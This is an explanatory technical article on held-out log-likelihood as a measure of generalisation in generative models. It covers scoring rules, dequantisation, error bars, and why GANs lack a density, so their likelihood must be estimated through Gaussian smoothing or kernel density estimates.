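# Held-out log-likelihood as a measure of generalisation, and its weaknesses for GANs and other implicit generative models

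## What does held-out log-likelihood measure?

Held-out log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a fitted model assigns to data not used to fit it. It is also called test log-likelihood or predictive log-likelihood. It can be used to score any model that assigns densities, from a bell curve for people's heights to a neural network trained on photographs. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) described it as the default measure for generative models of images. By then it was already hard to apply to some of them, because generative adversarial networks (GANs), which appeared in 2014, produce images without assigning them densities.

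The underlying task is density estimation, which means estimating an unknown density $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ from data points drawn independently from it. The modeller picks a family of densities $p_\theta(x)$, each integrating to one, and looks for parameters $\theta$ that bring $p_\theta$ close to $p_{\text{data}}$. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the $\theta$ with the highest average $\log p_\theta(x)$ over the available data. Taking logarithms turns a product of many tiny numbers into a sum without changing the ranking of candidate parameters.

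A high average on the fitting data proves little by itself. Theis and colleagues give the extreme case, a model that amounts to a lookup table: store every training image and put a very narrow Gaussian around each. As the Gaussians shrink, the density at the stored images grows without limit, while an image from outside the store, which lies far from every spike, gets a density close to zero. So practitioners divide the data before they start. They fit on the training set and compute the score on the $M$ points they kept back:

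$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(x_m).$$

Log-likelihood is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Papers on images often report bits per dimension instead, which is $-\hat{L}/(D\ln 2)$ for data with $D$ dimensions, so lower is better. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so even a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 21 nats per image.

### The link to KL divergence

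With more and more held-out data, $\hat{L}$ settles on its expected value under the true distribution. Add and subtract $\log p_{\text{data}}(x)$ inside that expectation and it splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] = \int p_{\text{data}}(x)\log p_{\text{data}}(x)\,dx \;-\; \int p_{\text{data}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx.$$

The last integral is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model to the data distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The other integral is the negative entropy of the data, which does not depend on $\theta$. Ranking models by expected log-likelihood is therefore the same as ranking them by KL divergence. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, use this identity to justify the measure, and they add that $\hat{L}$ converges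 even if the model family does not contain the true distribution. Convergence does require independent test points and a finite expectation.

The constant, which is the entropy of the data distribution, is unknown for photographs, so a score of, say, 3 bits per dimension does not show how far the model is from perfect. Only differences between models are meaningful, and only on the same data in the same units. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that weather forecast scores from different sets of cases mix the skill of the forecaster with the predictability of the weather. Units matter because recording pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 adds $\log 255$, about 5.5 nats, to the log-density for every dimension. Densities can exceed one, so a positive log-likelihood does not indicate an error.

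The direction of the divergence also matters. The integral weights the log-ratio by the *data* density, so the divergence rises sharply when the model assigns tiny density to regions where data occur. Density placed in empty regions raises it only indirectly, by leaving less for the regions with data. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of several. Maximum likelihood gives a Gaussian wide enough to cover all the data, along with a good deal of empty space. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAN training does in an idealised case, gives a Gaussian that fits one cluster well and misses other parts of the data.

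### Log-likelihood as code length

Held-out log-likelihood also measures how well a model compresses new data. If a discrete model gives an outcome $x$ the probability $P_\theta(x)$, a code designed for that model uses about $-\log_2 P_\theta(x)$ bits to encode it, so more probable outcomes get shorter codewords. The negative held-out log-likelihood in base 2 is then the average number of bits per data point needed to store new data losslessly with this code. Even a perfect model needs as many bits as the entropy of the data. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed because the code fits the wrong distribution.

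For continuous data, negative log-likelihood can still be read as a code length once the precision is fixed. Rounding to cells of width $\delta$ adds roughly $-\log_2\delta$ bits per dimension for every model, so models can still be compared. Image pixels are already integers, so a continuous density's score on them is meaningful only after dequantisation, which adds noise to the pixel values.

### A worked example

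Let the data come from $N(0,1)$, the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and consider three models $N(0,\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma$ equal to 0.5, 1 and 2. The log-density of such a model at $x$ is $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - x^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The average of $x^2$ under the data is 1, so the expected score is

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This comes to −2.226 nats for $\sigma=0.5$, −1.419 for the correct $\sigma=1$, and −1.737 for $\sigma=2$. The best attainable score is the negative entropy of the true distribution, −1.419. The two wrong models fall short of it by 0.807 and 0.318 nats, which are the KL divergences from the true distribution to each model. Codes based on these models would use 1.16 and 0.46 more bits per observation than the optimal code.

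Both models miss the standard deviation by a factor of two, yet the narrow one loses two and a half times as much. At $x=0$ the narrow model's log-density is 1.39 nats higher than the wide model's, its largest advantage at any point. At $x=3$ its log-density is −18.2 against −2.7 for the wide model, a deficit of more than 15 nats. Only about one draw in 370 falls that far out, but the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that the logarithm severely penalises forecasts that put low probability on outcomes that then happen.

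### Why the logarithm?

The score averages the log density rather than the density itself because the logarithm makes it a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule, a concept whose theory grew out of weather forecasting, takes a stated distribution and an outcome and returns a number. It is *proper* if a forecaster who believes in a distribution $Q$ gets the best expected score by stating $Q$, and *strictly proper* if every other statement does worse. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, and the KL identity above proves that it is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat maximum likelihood as one of a wider class of methods that each fit a model by optimising a strictly proper score. Although the definition refers to a forecaster's beliefs, *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that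 the property also matters for choosing parameters. An improper rule would pull the fit away from the true distribution, however much data was available.

The plain density is an improper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery give a counterexample, and the three Gaussians are another. The table also has a column for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a strictly proper rule popular in meteorology. The CRPS integrates the squared difference between the model's cumulative distribution function and a step function at the observed value.

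| Model | Expected log-density (higher is better) | Expected density (higher is better) | Expected CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | −2.226 | 0.357 | 0.610 |
| σ = 1 (true) | −1.419 | 0.282 | 0.564 |
| σ = 2 | −1.737 | 0.178 | 0.656 |

Averaging raw densities ranks the too-narrow model above the true one, and shrinking $\sigma$ further would raise its score again. Both proper rules rank the true model first, but log-density ranks the wide model second, while CRPS ranks the narrow one second. Waghmare and Ziegel state that, in general, proper rules can order imperfect models differently even with infinite data. Every model of natural images is imperfect, so using a proper rule is not enough to determine which of two image models is better.

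Unlike other proper scoring rules, the logarithmic score is local, meaning that it depends only on the density the model gave to the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery report José Bernardo's 1979 theorem that, under regularity conditions, every proper local rule is the log-density times a non-negative constant, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Bernardo considered locality a virtue because he thought only the probability near the true value should count for or against a scientist. Gneiting and Raftery find this debatable. Meteorologists often want a rule that gives credit for near misses, and the logarithmic score gives none for density placed close to the observed value but not on it.

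### Two senses of generalisation

People who say that a model "generalises well" may mean that its held-out score is high, or that its generalisation gap (the average log-likelihood on the training data minus that on the held-out data) is small. These criteria can rank two models in opposite orders, because the model with the higher held-out score can also have the larger gap.

A model can have a larger gap between training and held-out log-likelihood than another model and still predict new data better. Suppose model A averages −80 nats per point on its training data and −90 on held-out data, while model B averages −98 and −100. Judged by the gap, B generalises better, because its gap is 2 nats and A's is 10. But A's held-out log-likelihood is 10 nats per point higher, so A is the better model for predicting or compressing new data. A's gap comes from learning some accidents of its training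 sample, but A has also learned a good deal of structure that B missed.

A poor model can easily have a gap near zero. The Gaussian with $\sigma=2$ above, if chosen without looking at any data, has an expected gap of exactly zero but is still 0.318 nats worse than the true distribution. The gap measures how much the training score depended on the particular sample, not how good the model is. It is still useful. A change of units shifts the training and held-out scores equally, so it does not change the gap, and a gap that widens during training is the usual warning of overfitting.

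Held-out log-likelihood can overstate how well a model generalises if researchers consult the test set too often. Someone who tries a hundred models and keeps the one with the best test score has, to a small degree, fitted to the test set. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) warns against choosing one model from a large number this way. The common remedy is to choose the model on a separate validation set and leave the test set untouched until the end.

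### How precise is the number?

A different test set would give a different average. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the $M$ individual log-densities, the standard error of $\hat{L}$ is $s/\sqrt{M}$. Deshpande and colleagues use $\hat{L} \pm 2s/\sqrt{M}$ as an approximate 95% interval. In the Gaussian example with 100 test points, the standard error is 0.07 nats for the true model and 0.28 nats for the narrow model. The narrow model's standard error is larger because its average depends far more on the few points that fall in the tails.

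To call one model better than another, Deshpande and colleagues ask that the two intervals not overlap. That is a safe rule and often a wasteful one. Some images are hard for every model (a cluttered street, say) and some are easy for every model (a plain sky), so the scores of two models on the same test set rise and fall together. Subtracting them image by image removes the shared part. With $d_m = \log p_A(x_m) - \log p_B(x_m)$, the standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the $d_m$ divided by $\sqrt{M}$, and

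$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathrm{Var}(\log p_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\log p_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_A, \log p_B).$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that log-likelihoods vary across 10,000 test images with a standard deviation of 200 nats under each model, and that the correlation between the models is 0.99. Each average has a standard error of 2 nats, so under the non-overlap rule the averages would have to differ by more than 8 nats. The paired standard error is only 0.28 nats, so a difference of 2 nats is about seven standard errors from zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a free reduction in variance. Miller writes about testing language models, but the algebra is the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing as a general practice.

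The individual differences in log score can also show which data points account for the gap between two models. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation* compares two regressions that predict whether households in Bangladesh would switch away from a well with arsenic in it. One uses the arsenic level and the other uses its logarithm. With each household scored by a model fitted to the rest, the total log score was 16.4 nats higher for the logarithmic version, with a standard error of 4.4. A plot of the differences showed that the gap came from 10 to 15 households that had not switched despite high arsenic levels.

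When a few points largely determine the result like this, the normal approximation behind the interval may be inaccurate. Log-density terms can be very skewed, and the approximation improves only as the test set grows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) gives a rough minimum size for language-model tests in its title. Dependence between test points can also make the interval too narrow. Miller found standard errors three times too small on a reading test where many questions shared a passage, and patches cut from the same photograph would raise the same problem.

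All these formulas assume that the individual log-densities are correct. Burger (2026) applies the paired formula to patients in *Reference-based sensitivity analysis for bounded longitudinal outcomes*, and notes that such standard errors describe variation across subjects but leave out numerical error in the likelihood. When a model's density has to be approximated, the numerical error can be larger than the sampling error, so a test set of ten thousand images can give a very narrow interval around a wrong value. The formulas also treat the fitted model as fixed, so they don't measure how much the score would change if the network were retrained from another random start.

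### Which generative models have a density?

How a model is built determines whether we can compute $\log p_\theta(x)$. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) covers the model families below.

Autoregressive models order the components of a data point, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and predict a distribution for each component from those before it. By the chain rule of probability, $p_\theta(x)=\prod_i p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$, so the exact log-likelihood is the sum of the logs of the conditional terms. Generating a data point is slower than computing its likelihood, because each component must be sampled after the ones before it.

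Normalising flows produce $x$ by passing simple noise $z$, usually Gaussian, through a chain of invertible transformations. Running the chain backwards recovers $z$ from $x$, and correcting the density of $z$ for how much the transformations stretch or squeeze space gives the exact density of $x$. Every layer must therefore be invertible, and $z$ must have as many dimensions as the data.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) draw a latent variable $z$, usually of much lower dimension than the data, and a decoder network turns it into a distribution $p(x\mid z)$ over data points. The density of $x$ exists, but it is an integral over every $z$ that might have produced $x$, which cannot be computed exactly for a neural decoder. A second network, the encoder, estimates which values of $z$ are likely for a given $x$, and training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the evidence lower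 bound (ELBO).

GANs also turn noise into data with a generator network, but they train it alongside a discriminator network. The discriminator learns to tell generated samples from real ones, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. The resulting model is implicit, meaning that it is easy to sample from but has no formula for the density at a given point.

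Diffusion models add noise to data in many small steps until only noise remains, and train a network to reverse the steps. To generate a sample, they start from pure noise and apply the learned reversal. Like a VAE, the step-by-step version gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Only some variants give a more precise value.

Because GANs lack a density, researchers mostly judged them by scores computed from generated images. The Inception score uses a trained classifier (the Inception network) and is high when the classifier is confident about each image and its labels vary widely across the set. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses features from the same kind of classifier. It fits one Gaussian to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, then measures the distance between the two, so lower is better. Neither score measures the probability a model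 gives to an image it has not seen. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) proposes a sample-based score that does use a held-out set, and says that both earlier scores fail to capture the key aspect of generalisation.

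## Why does a GAN have no likelihood of its own?

A probability density is probability per unit of volume, so a distribution has one only relative to some way of measuring volume. A distribution has density $p$ with respect to a measure $\mu$ if the probability of every region $A$ equals $\int_A p(x)\,d\mu(x)$. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou note in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) that such a $p$ exists if and only if every region with zero volume under $\mu$ also has zero probability. For the throw of a die, $\mu$ counts outcomes and the density is the probability of each face. For images, $\mu$ is usually volume in a space with one axis per pixel value. Most GANs have no density with respect to this volume, because they put all their probability on a set whose volume is zero.

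Even where a density exists, its value depends on the coordinates, including their units. According to *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020), an invertible change of representation can produce any ranking of data points by density. Such a change does not affect comparisons between models, because it adds the same amount to every model's log-density at a given point. But this holds only if all the models have densities relative to the same volume.

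### Integer pixels and dequantisation

Volume causes trouble even for models that have a density. Image files usually store each pixel value as an integer from 0 to 255, so real images sit on a grid of isolated points. A model that contains no information about images can place a narrow Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ on each of the 256 integers, with equal weight, for every pixel. Its log-density per pixel at any integer is about $-\log 256 - \log(s\sqrt{2\pi})$. With $s=0.001$ that is 0.44 nats, and every further tenfold narrowing adds 2.3 nats. For a 784-pixel greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each tenfold narrowing adds 1,805 nats.

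Held-out images expose a lookup table of training images but not this trick, because their pixels take the same integer values as those in the training set. Theis and colleagues attribute the problem to the data being discrete. A discrete distribution has a differential entropy (the entropy computed from densities) of minus infinity, so the score has no upper limit.

The standard cure is dequantisation. Before fitting and before testing, the modeller adds noise $u$, drawn uniformly from $[0,1)$ for each of the $D$ pixel values, to the integer image $x$. Let $P$ be the true distribution of integer images and $q$ the model's density. Then

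$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(x+u)\right] = \sum_x P(x)\int_{[0,1)^D}\log q(x+u)\,du \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\log\int_{[0,1)^D} q(x+u)\,du = \sum_x P(x)\log Q(x).$$

The middle step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. $Q(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the unit cube whose corner is $x$. This probability is at most one, so the score can no longer rise above zero. The model made of spikes now scores very badly because almost all the noisy values land between its spikes. The bound also restores the link to compression. As *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains, the negative of the left-hand side is an upper limit on the space needed to store the integer images losslessly with a code built from $Q$.

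The two sides are equal only if the model's density is flat within every cube, which is an awkward shape for a neural network to learn. Ho, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Flow++*, a normalising flow for images, showed that the gap is the average KL divergence between the noise and the model's own distribution inside the cube. Their alternative, variational dequantisation, trains a second flow to generate the noise for each image and corrects the score to account for it. They compared the two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs, using networks of about equal size that had not yet finished training. Uniform noise worsened the score by about 0.127 bits per dimension, or 270 nats per image, and gave a generalisation gap of about 0.06 bits per dimension, compared with 0.02 for variational dequantisation. The score also depends on the number of noise samples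 used in testing. The finished model scored 3.12 bits per dimension with one sample per image and 3.08 with 16,384. So a difference of a tenth of a bit per dimension between two published models may come from the treatment of the noise.

*Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) notes that dequantisation is still standard practice but causes a mismatch in diffusion models. These models are trained on integer images with Gaussian noise added, then tested on images with uniform noise added.

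### Rescaling the pixels

Many papers divide the noisy pixel values by 256 so that they lie between 0 and 1, which raises the log-density by $\log 256 = 5.545$ nats, or 8 bits, per dimension. To turn a log-likelihood $L$ on this scale into bits per dimension for the original integers, one has to take the 8 bits back:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = 8 - \frac{L}{D\ln 2}.$$

Scaling pixels to run from −1 to 1, as in *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023), makes the bins twice as wide, so the correction is 7 bits.

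A model that spreads its density uniformly over all images gives a simple check on the sign of the correction, which is easy to get wrong. On the 0-to-1 scale, its density is 1 everywhere and its log-likelihood is 0 nats. In the original units, it needs 8 bits per dimension, the same as storing the raw file. The appendix of *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes adding $\log 256$ to each pixel's log-likelihood to obtain a bound on the discrete log-probability. That would give the uniform model a log-probability above zero, which is impossible, so the constant has to be subtracted. The error doesn't affect training, because a constant does not change which parameters are best, but it would change a reported score by 16 bits per dimension.

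By the same arithmetic, no model can average more than $784 \times 5.545 = 4{,}347$ nats per image on dequantised MNIST with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

### A generator's outputs fill no volume

A GAN's generator $G$ turns $d$ random numbers into $D$ pixel values, and $d$ is usually far smaller than $D$. The progressive GAN of 2017, for example, makes images with about 3 million pixel values from 512 random numbers. In the simplest case, $d=1$, $D=2$ and the generator maps its one random number onto a straight line in the plane. As a disc of radius $\epsilon$ around a point on the line shrinks, the probability inside it falls in proportion to $\epsilon$ but its area falls in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, so probability per unit area grows without limit. Around any point off the line, a small enough disc contains no probability at all. The density is therefore infinite on the line and zero everywhere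 else. In general, the probability per unit volume around a point on the generator's surface grows like $\epsilon^{-(D-d)}$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks, which is very fast when $D-d$ is in the hundreds or millions.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that if a generator consists of affine layers and the usual pointwise nonlinearities, its outputs lie in a countable collection of manifolds (smooth curved surfaces) with at most $d$ dimensions. When $d<D$, the total volume of these manifolds is zero. Continuity alone would not guarantee this, because some continuous curves fill an entire square. The argument does not apply to a generator with as many latent as data dimensions, and if such a generator is also invertible, it has an exact density.

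If the data have positive density throughout pixel space, then with probability one a held-out image has zero density under the generator, as *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) notes. The same is true of dequantised images, because the added noise spreads them over cubes with positive volume, while the generator's surface has zero volume. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average log-likelihood is minus infinity too, and the KL divergence between the data and the generator is infinite.

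The problem remains even if we leave out the noise and suppose that real images lie on a thin surface of their own. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the KL divergence is infinite in both directions unless the two surfaces align perfectly, which an arbitrarily small random nudge would prevent. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with two parallel vertical lines in the plane, one for the data and one for the generator, at a distance $\theta$. The KL divergence is zero at $\theta=0$ and infinite for every other $\theta$, so a generator that misses slightly scores no better than one that misses by a lot. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, is $|\theta|$. In published results, the infinity may appear as a huge finite number. *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (Huang, Makhzani and colleagues,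 2020) mentions lossless compression figures for GANs of $10^{14}$ bits per dimension, when the uniform model needs 8.

A generator's distribution can have a density along its own surface, relative to the surface's $d$-dimensional volume. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, illustrate this with a curve in the plane, where the probability of a region is the integral of the density along the part of the curve inside it. But this density cannot rank models on held-out images, because each generator has a different surface and the images generally lie on none of them. The densities also have different units when the generators have different numbers of latent dimensions. With 10 latent dimensions, the density would be per unit of 10-dimensional volume, and with 50, it would be per unit of 50-dimensional volume.

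A better objection is that generated images end up as 8-bit files, and a generator followed by rounding does assign ordinary probabilities to integer images. The probability of a held-out image is then the chance that a random $z$ produces something within half a grey level of it in every pixel. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, took several GANs that produce highly realistic images and used gradient descent to search for the $z$ whose output best matched a given image. The search usually found a near-perfect match for images that the GAN itself had generated. For training images, it found realistic pictures of something else, such as a different bird from the one in the photograph. The mean squared error per pixel for training images ranged from 0.008 to 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale, which means a typical error of 23 to 37 grey levels. Gradient descent can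 miss the best $z$, but its success on generated images makes that an unlikely explanation for errors this large. So rounding replaces an undefined density with a probability that is zero for practically every real image.

### Adding noise to the generator

The usual repair is to surround each generated image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. The density of an image $x$ then becomes

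$$p_\sigma(x) = \int \mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\,G(z),\,\sigma^2 I\right)p(z)\,dz.$$

The Gaussian inside the integral is an observation model, and $p_\sigma$ averages it over all the latent inputs. This density is positive everywhere, so every held-out image gets a finite log-likelihood. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) adopted this definition in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* to compare GANs with VAEs, and Friedman and Weiss applied it to modern GANs. The integral is still hard to compute.

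Adding Gaussian noise means evaluating a different model from the one that GAN training produced. A sample from $p_\sigma$ is a generated image plus random grain, while the GAN's own sample is the clean image. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that the noise level giving the best likelihood was around 0.1 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 26 grey levels. Papers leave this noise out of the sample images they display, they noted, so the images and the likelihoods come from different distributions. They called the noise term "clearly incorrect for the problem", though necessary to make maximum likelihood work, and Huang and colleagues call the Gaussian choice "rather arbitrary". Letting $\sigma$ shrink to zero does not recover the GAN's own likelihood. The noisy samples approach the clean ones, but $\log p_\sigma(x)$ goes to minus infinity for any image off the generator's surface.

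### How much depends on σ

Take an MNIST image and suppose that the closest output the generator can produce has a root-mean-square error $r$ of 0.1 per pixel. The logarithm of the Gaussian at that output is

$$-\frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{D r^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The left-hand term rewards a small $\sigma$, because a narrow Gaussian is tall. The right-hand term charges for the error in units of $\sigma$.

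| σ | Height term (nats) | Error term (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 541 | −98 | 443 |
| 0.1 | 1,085 | −392 | 693 |
| 0.05 | 1,628 | −1,568 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 2,890 | −39,200 | −36,310 |

The generator is the same in every row. Doubling $\sigma$ from its best value costs 249 nats, halving it costs 633, and a tenfold reduction costs 37,003. To find the best value, set the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero:

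$$-\frac{D}{\sigma} + \frac{D r^2}{\sigma^3} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma = r.$$

The noise should be as large as the typical error, $r$. The total log-likelihood is then $-\tfrac{D}{2}\left(\log(2\pi r^2)+1\right)$, so a generator that halved its error would gain $784\log 2$, or 543 nats.

This calculation uses only the best latent input, but $p_\sigma$ averages over all of them. Taking the same derivative through the integral shows that $\sigma^2$ should equal the squared error per pixel averaged over the plausible values of $z$ for the image, which is somewhat larger than the smallest error. If the generator is roughly linear near the best $z$ and the prior is roughly flat there, then $\sigma^2 = r^2 D/(D-d)$, which makes $\sigma$ about 3% larger for 784 pixels and 50 latent dimensions. Friedman and Weiss set $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared reconstruction error on training images.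 They describe this as the maximum-likelihood choice, and it is a close approximation because the difference is so small. Wu and colleagues picked $\sigma$ on a validation set. Using one value for every image is a compromise, since they found that the best $\sigma$ is smaller for images of the digit 1 and larger for images of the digit 2.

With $\sigma$ tuned like this, a GAN's score can be little more than its reconstruction error in other units. Friedman and Weiss tested two GANs on CIFAR-10, BigGAN-DiffAug and StyleGAN-XL, with $\sigma^2$ equal to 0.008 and 0.018 respectively. For these values, the formula for the best Gaussian term gives 6.56 and 7.15 bits per dimension after conversion to 8-bit units. The scores they reported, from a full estimate of the integral, were 6.68 and 7.27. Their GANs for larger images scored between 0.03 and 0.7 bits worse than the formula predicts. StyleGAN-XL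 makes some of the most realistic CIFAR-10 images of any GAN, yet by this measure it saves less than one bit per dimension over a model that considers all images equally likely. The score reflects the pixel-by-pixel distance between real images and the generator's surface, and depends very little on how realistic the generated images are.

### VAEs with a learned σ

A VAE already has a likelihood, since its decoder outputs a distribution $p(x\mid z)$ and training fits that distribution to the data. Its designer can fix $\sigma$, learn a single value, or let the decoder predict a separate $\sigma$ for each pixel as a function of $z$. To compare training methods on equal terms, Wu and colleagues gave all their main models the same fixed $\sigma$, which they acknowledged constrained the VAEs. The best of these models, a VAE with 50 latent dimensions, averaged about 991 nats on test images, while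 a VAE that predicted its own variances reached at least 2,200. For 8-bit pixel values, that is a fall from 6.2 bits per dimension to at most 4.0.

They explain that pixels near the border of an MNIST image are always close to 0. A model with a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.1 has to spread its density for such a pixel over a wide range of greys, and scores at best 1.38 nats on it. After dequantisation, a black pixel varies only between 0 and 1/256. A decoder that has learned this can shrink $\sigma$ to 0.0011 there and score 5.37 nats. With 300 such pixels, the gain is almost 1,200 nats per image, which is about the whole difference between the two VAEs. This gain is unrelated to the shapes of digits. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their fixed-$\sigma$ scores with those of models that have a more flexible observation model. The GANs were trained without an observation model, and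 experiments are needed to test whether this handicap explains their lower scores.

Freedom to choose the variance also allows the unlimited scores that dequantisation was meant to prevent, at least on the training set. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that the training likelihood of a VAE with Gaussian outputs and unrestricted variances has no upper limit, even when the decoder has only one hidden layer. In their construction, the decoder's mean is the same training image $x_i$ for every $z$, and a plane through the origin divides the latent space in two. The variance stays near 1 on one side of the plane and shrinks towards zero on the other. The shrinking variance sends the density at $x_i$ to infinity. The side with variance near 1 keeps the density at every other training image above a small fixed value, so their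 log-likelihoods cannot fall far enough to compensate. The total log-likelihood therefore goes to infinity, although the model is useless because its distribution is a single round bump centred on one image.

Held-out images gain no likelihood from the narrow side, so a test set reveals the failure. Mattei and Frellsen observed something similar in practice with a VAE trained on the Frey Faces, a set of small photographs of one man's face. Without a limit on the variance, the training bound appeared to diverge while the model generalised worse and worse.

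Setting a minimum variance removes the problem. If no variance can fall below $\xi$, the log-likelihood per image cannot exceed $-\tfrac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\xi)$, which is the height term in the table above. For MNIST, a minimum standard deviation of $\sigma=0.01$ allows at most 2,890 nats. Mattei and Frellsen also show that models of black-and-white pixels do not need a minimum variance, because these models assign probabilities and the logarithm of a probability cannot be positive.

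For continuous images, the tension may not come only from the design of VAEs. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues review studies estimating that the intrinsic dimension of image datasets, roughly the number of ways in which the images can vary, is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of pixels. They prove that if the data do lie on such a low-dimensional surface, high-dimensional likelihoods are unavoidably numerically unstable. The surface has no volume, so a density that concentrates on it grows without limit there. The better such a model fits, the more its score depends on the noise or minimum variance the modeller has imposed.

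## Can the likelihood be estimated from generated samples alone?

The simplest way to score a model that only produces samples is to fit a density to the samples and test that density instead. Researchers usually did this with a kernel density estimate (KDE), also called a Parzen window estimate, in four steps:

1. Draw $N$ samples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from the model, usually 10,000.
2. Centre a Gaussian with standard deviation $h$, the bandwidth, on each sample and average the Gaussians:
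$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}\!\left(x;\,x_i,\,h^2 I\right).$$
3. Try a range of bandwidths and keep the one that gives a validation set the highest average $\log \hat f$.
4. Report the average $\log\hat f$ on the test set.

Bengio, Yao and Cho (2014), in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*, credit a 2010 report by Breuleux, Bengio and Vincent with the idea of estimating likelihood by fitting a kernel density estimate (KDE) to generated samples. According to Theis and colleagues, Breuleux's group suggested using at least as many samples as there are training images. Later papers settled on 10,000. *Deep Generative Stochastic Networks Trainable by Backprop* (2013) reported 214 nats on MNIST for a model that generates images through a chain of random steps. The first GAN paper, in 2014, reported 225 nats and used KDE scores as its numerical evidence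 of improvement over earlier models.

With unlimited samples, the KDE of a GAN is the density $p_\sigma$ of the previous section with $\sigma = h$, because both add Gaussian noise to the generator's outputs. By Jensen's inequality, the KDE score, averaged over draws of the samples, is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of this smoothed model. Many papers claimed that the score is a lower bound on the model's true log-likelihood, but for a GAN that is usually minus infinity, and no finite number can be a lower bound on it.

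### Bias and variance in 36 dimensions

KDE works well for data with one or two dimensions. To see what goes wrong with more, let the model and the test data both follow a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, so that the model is perfect. Averaged over all possible samples, the kernel at $x$ equals a Gaussian density with variance $1+h^2$ in every dimension instead of 1. On test data, the expected log-density of this wider Gaussian falls short of the truth by

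$$\frac{D}{2}\left[\log(1+h^2) - \frac{h^2}{1+h^2}\right].$$

With $D=36$, this bias is 3.48 nats for $h=1$ and 0.42 nats for $h=0.5$. Reducing it requires a smaller bandwidth, not more samples, but a smaller bandwidth increases the variance.

Let $k$ be the value at $x$ of the kernel around one random sample. The square of a Gaussian kernel is a constant times a narrower Gaussian, so the mean of $k^2$ also has a closed form. At a typical test point, where the squared length of $x$ is about $D$,

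$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[k^2]}{\mathbb{E}[k]^2} = \left(\frac{(1+h^2)^2}{h^2(2+h^2)}\right)^{D/2}\exp\!\left(\frac{D}{(1+h^2)(2+h^2)}\right).$$

The relative variance of $\hat f(x)$ is this ratio minus one, divided by $N$. The ratio is therefore roughly the number of samples at which the standard deviation of the estimate equals the quantity being estimated. For $D=36$ it is $7.2\times10^4$ when $h=1$ and $3.5\times10^{13}$ when $h=0.5$, so cutting the bias by 3 nats multiplies the samples needed by about 500 million. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the quantity being estimated would take a hundred times as many samples in each case.

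Theis and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to greyscale patches of 6 by 6 pixels from CIFAR-10, which have 36 dimensions. They knew this model's exact log-likelihood and compared it with a KDE estimate from samples. The estimate stayed far from the true value even with a very large number of samples, and they concluded that getting close would take a "completely infeasible" number.

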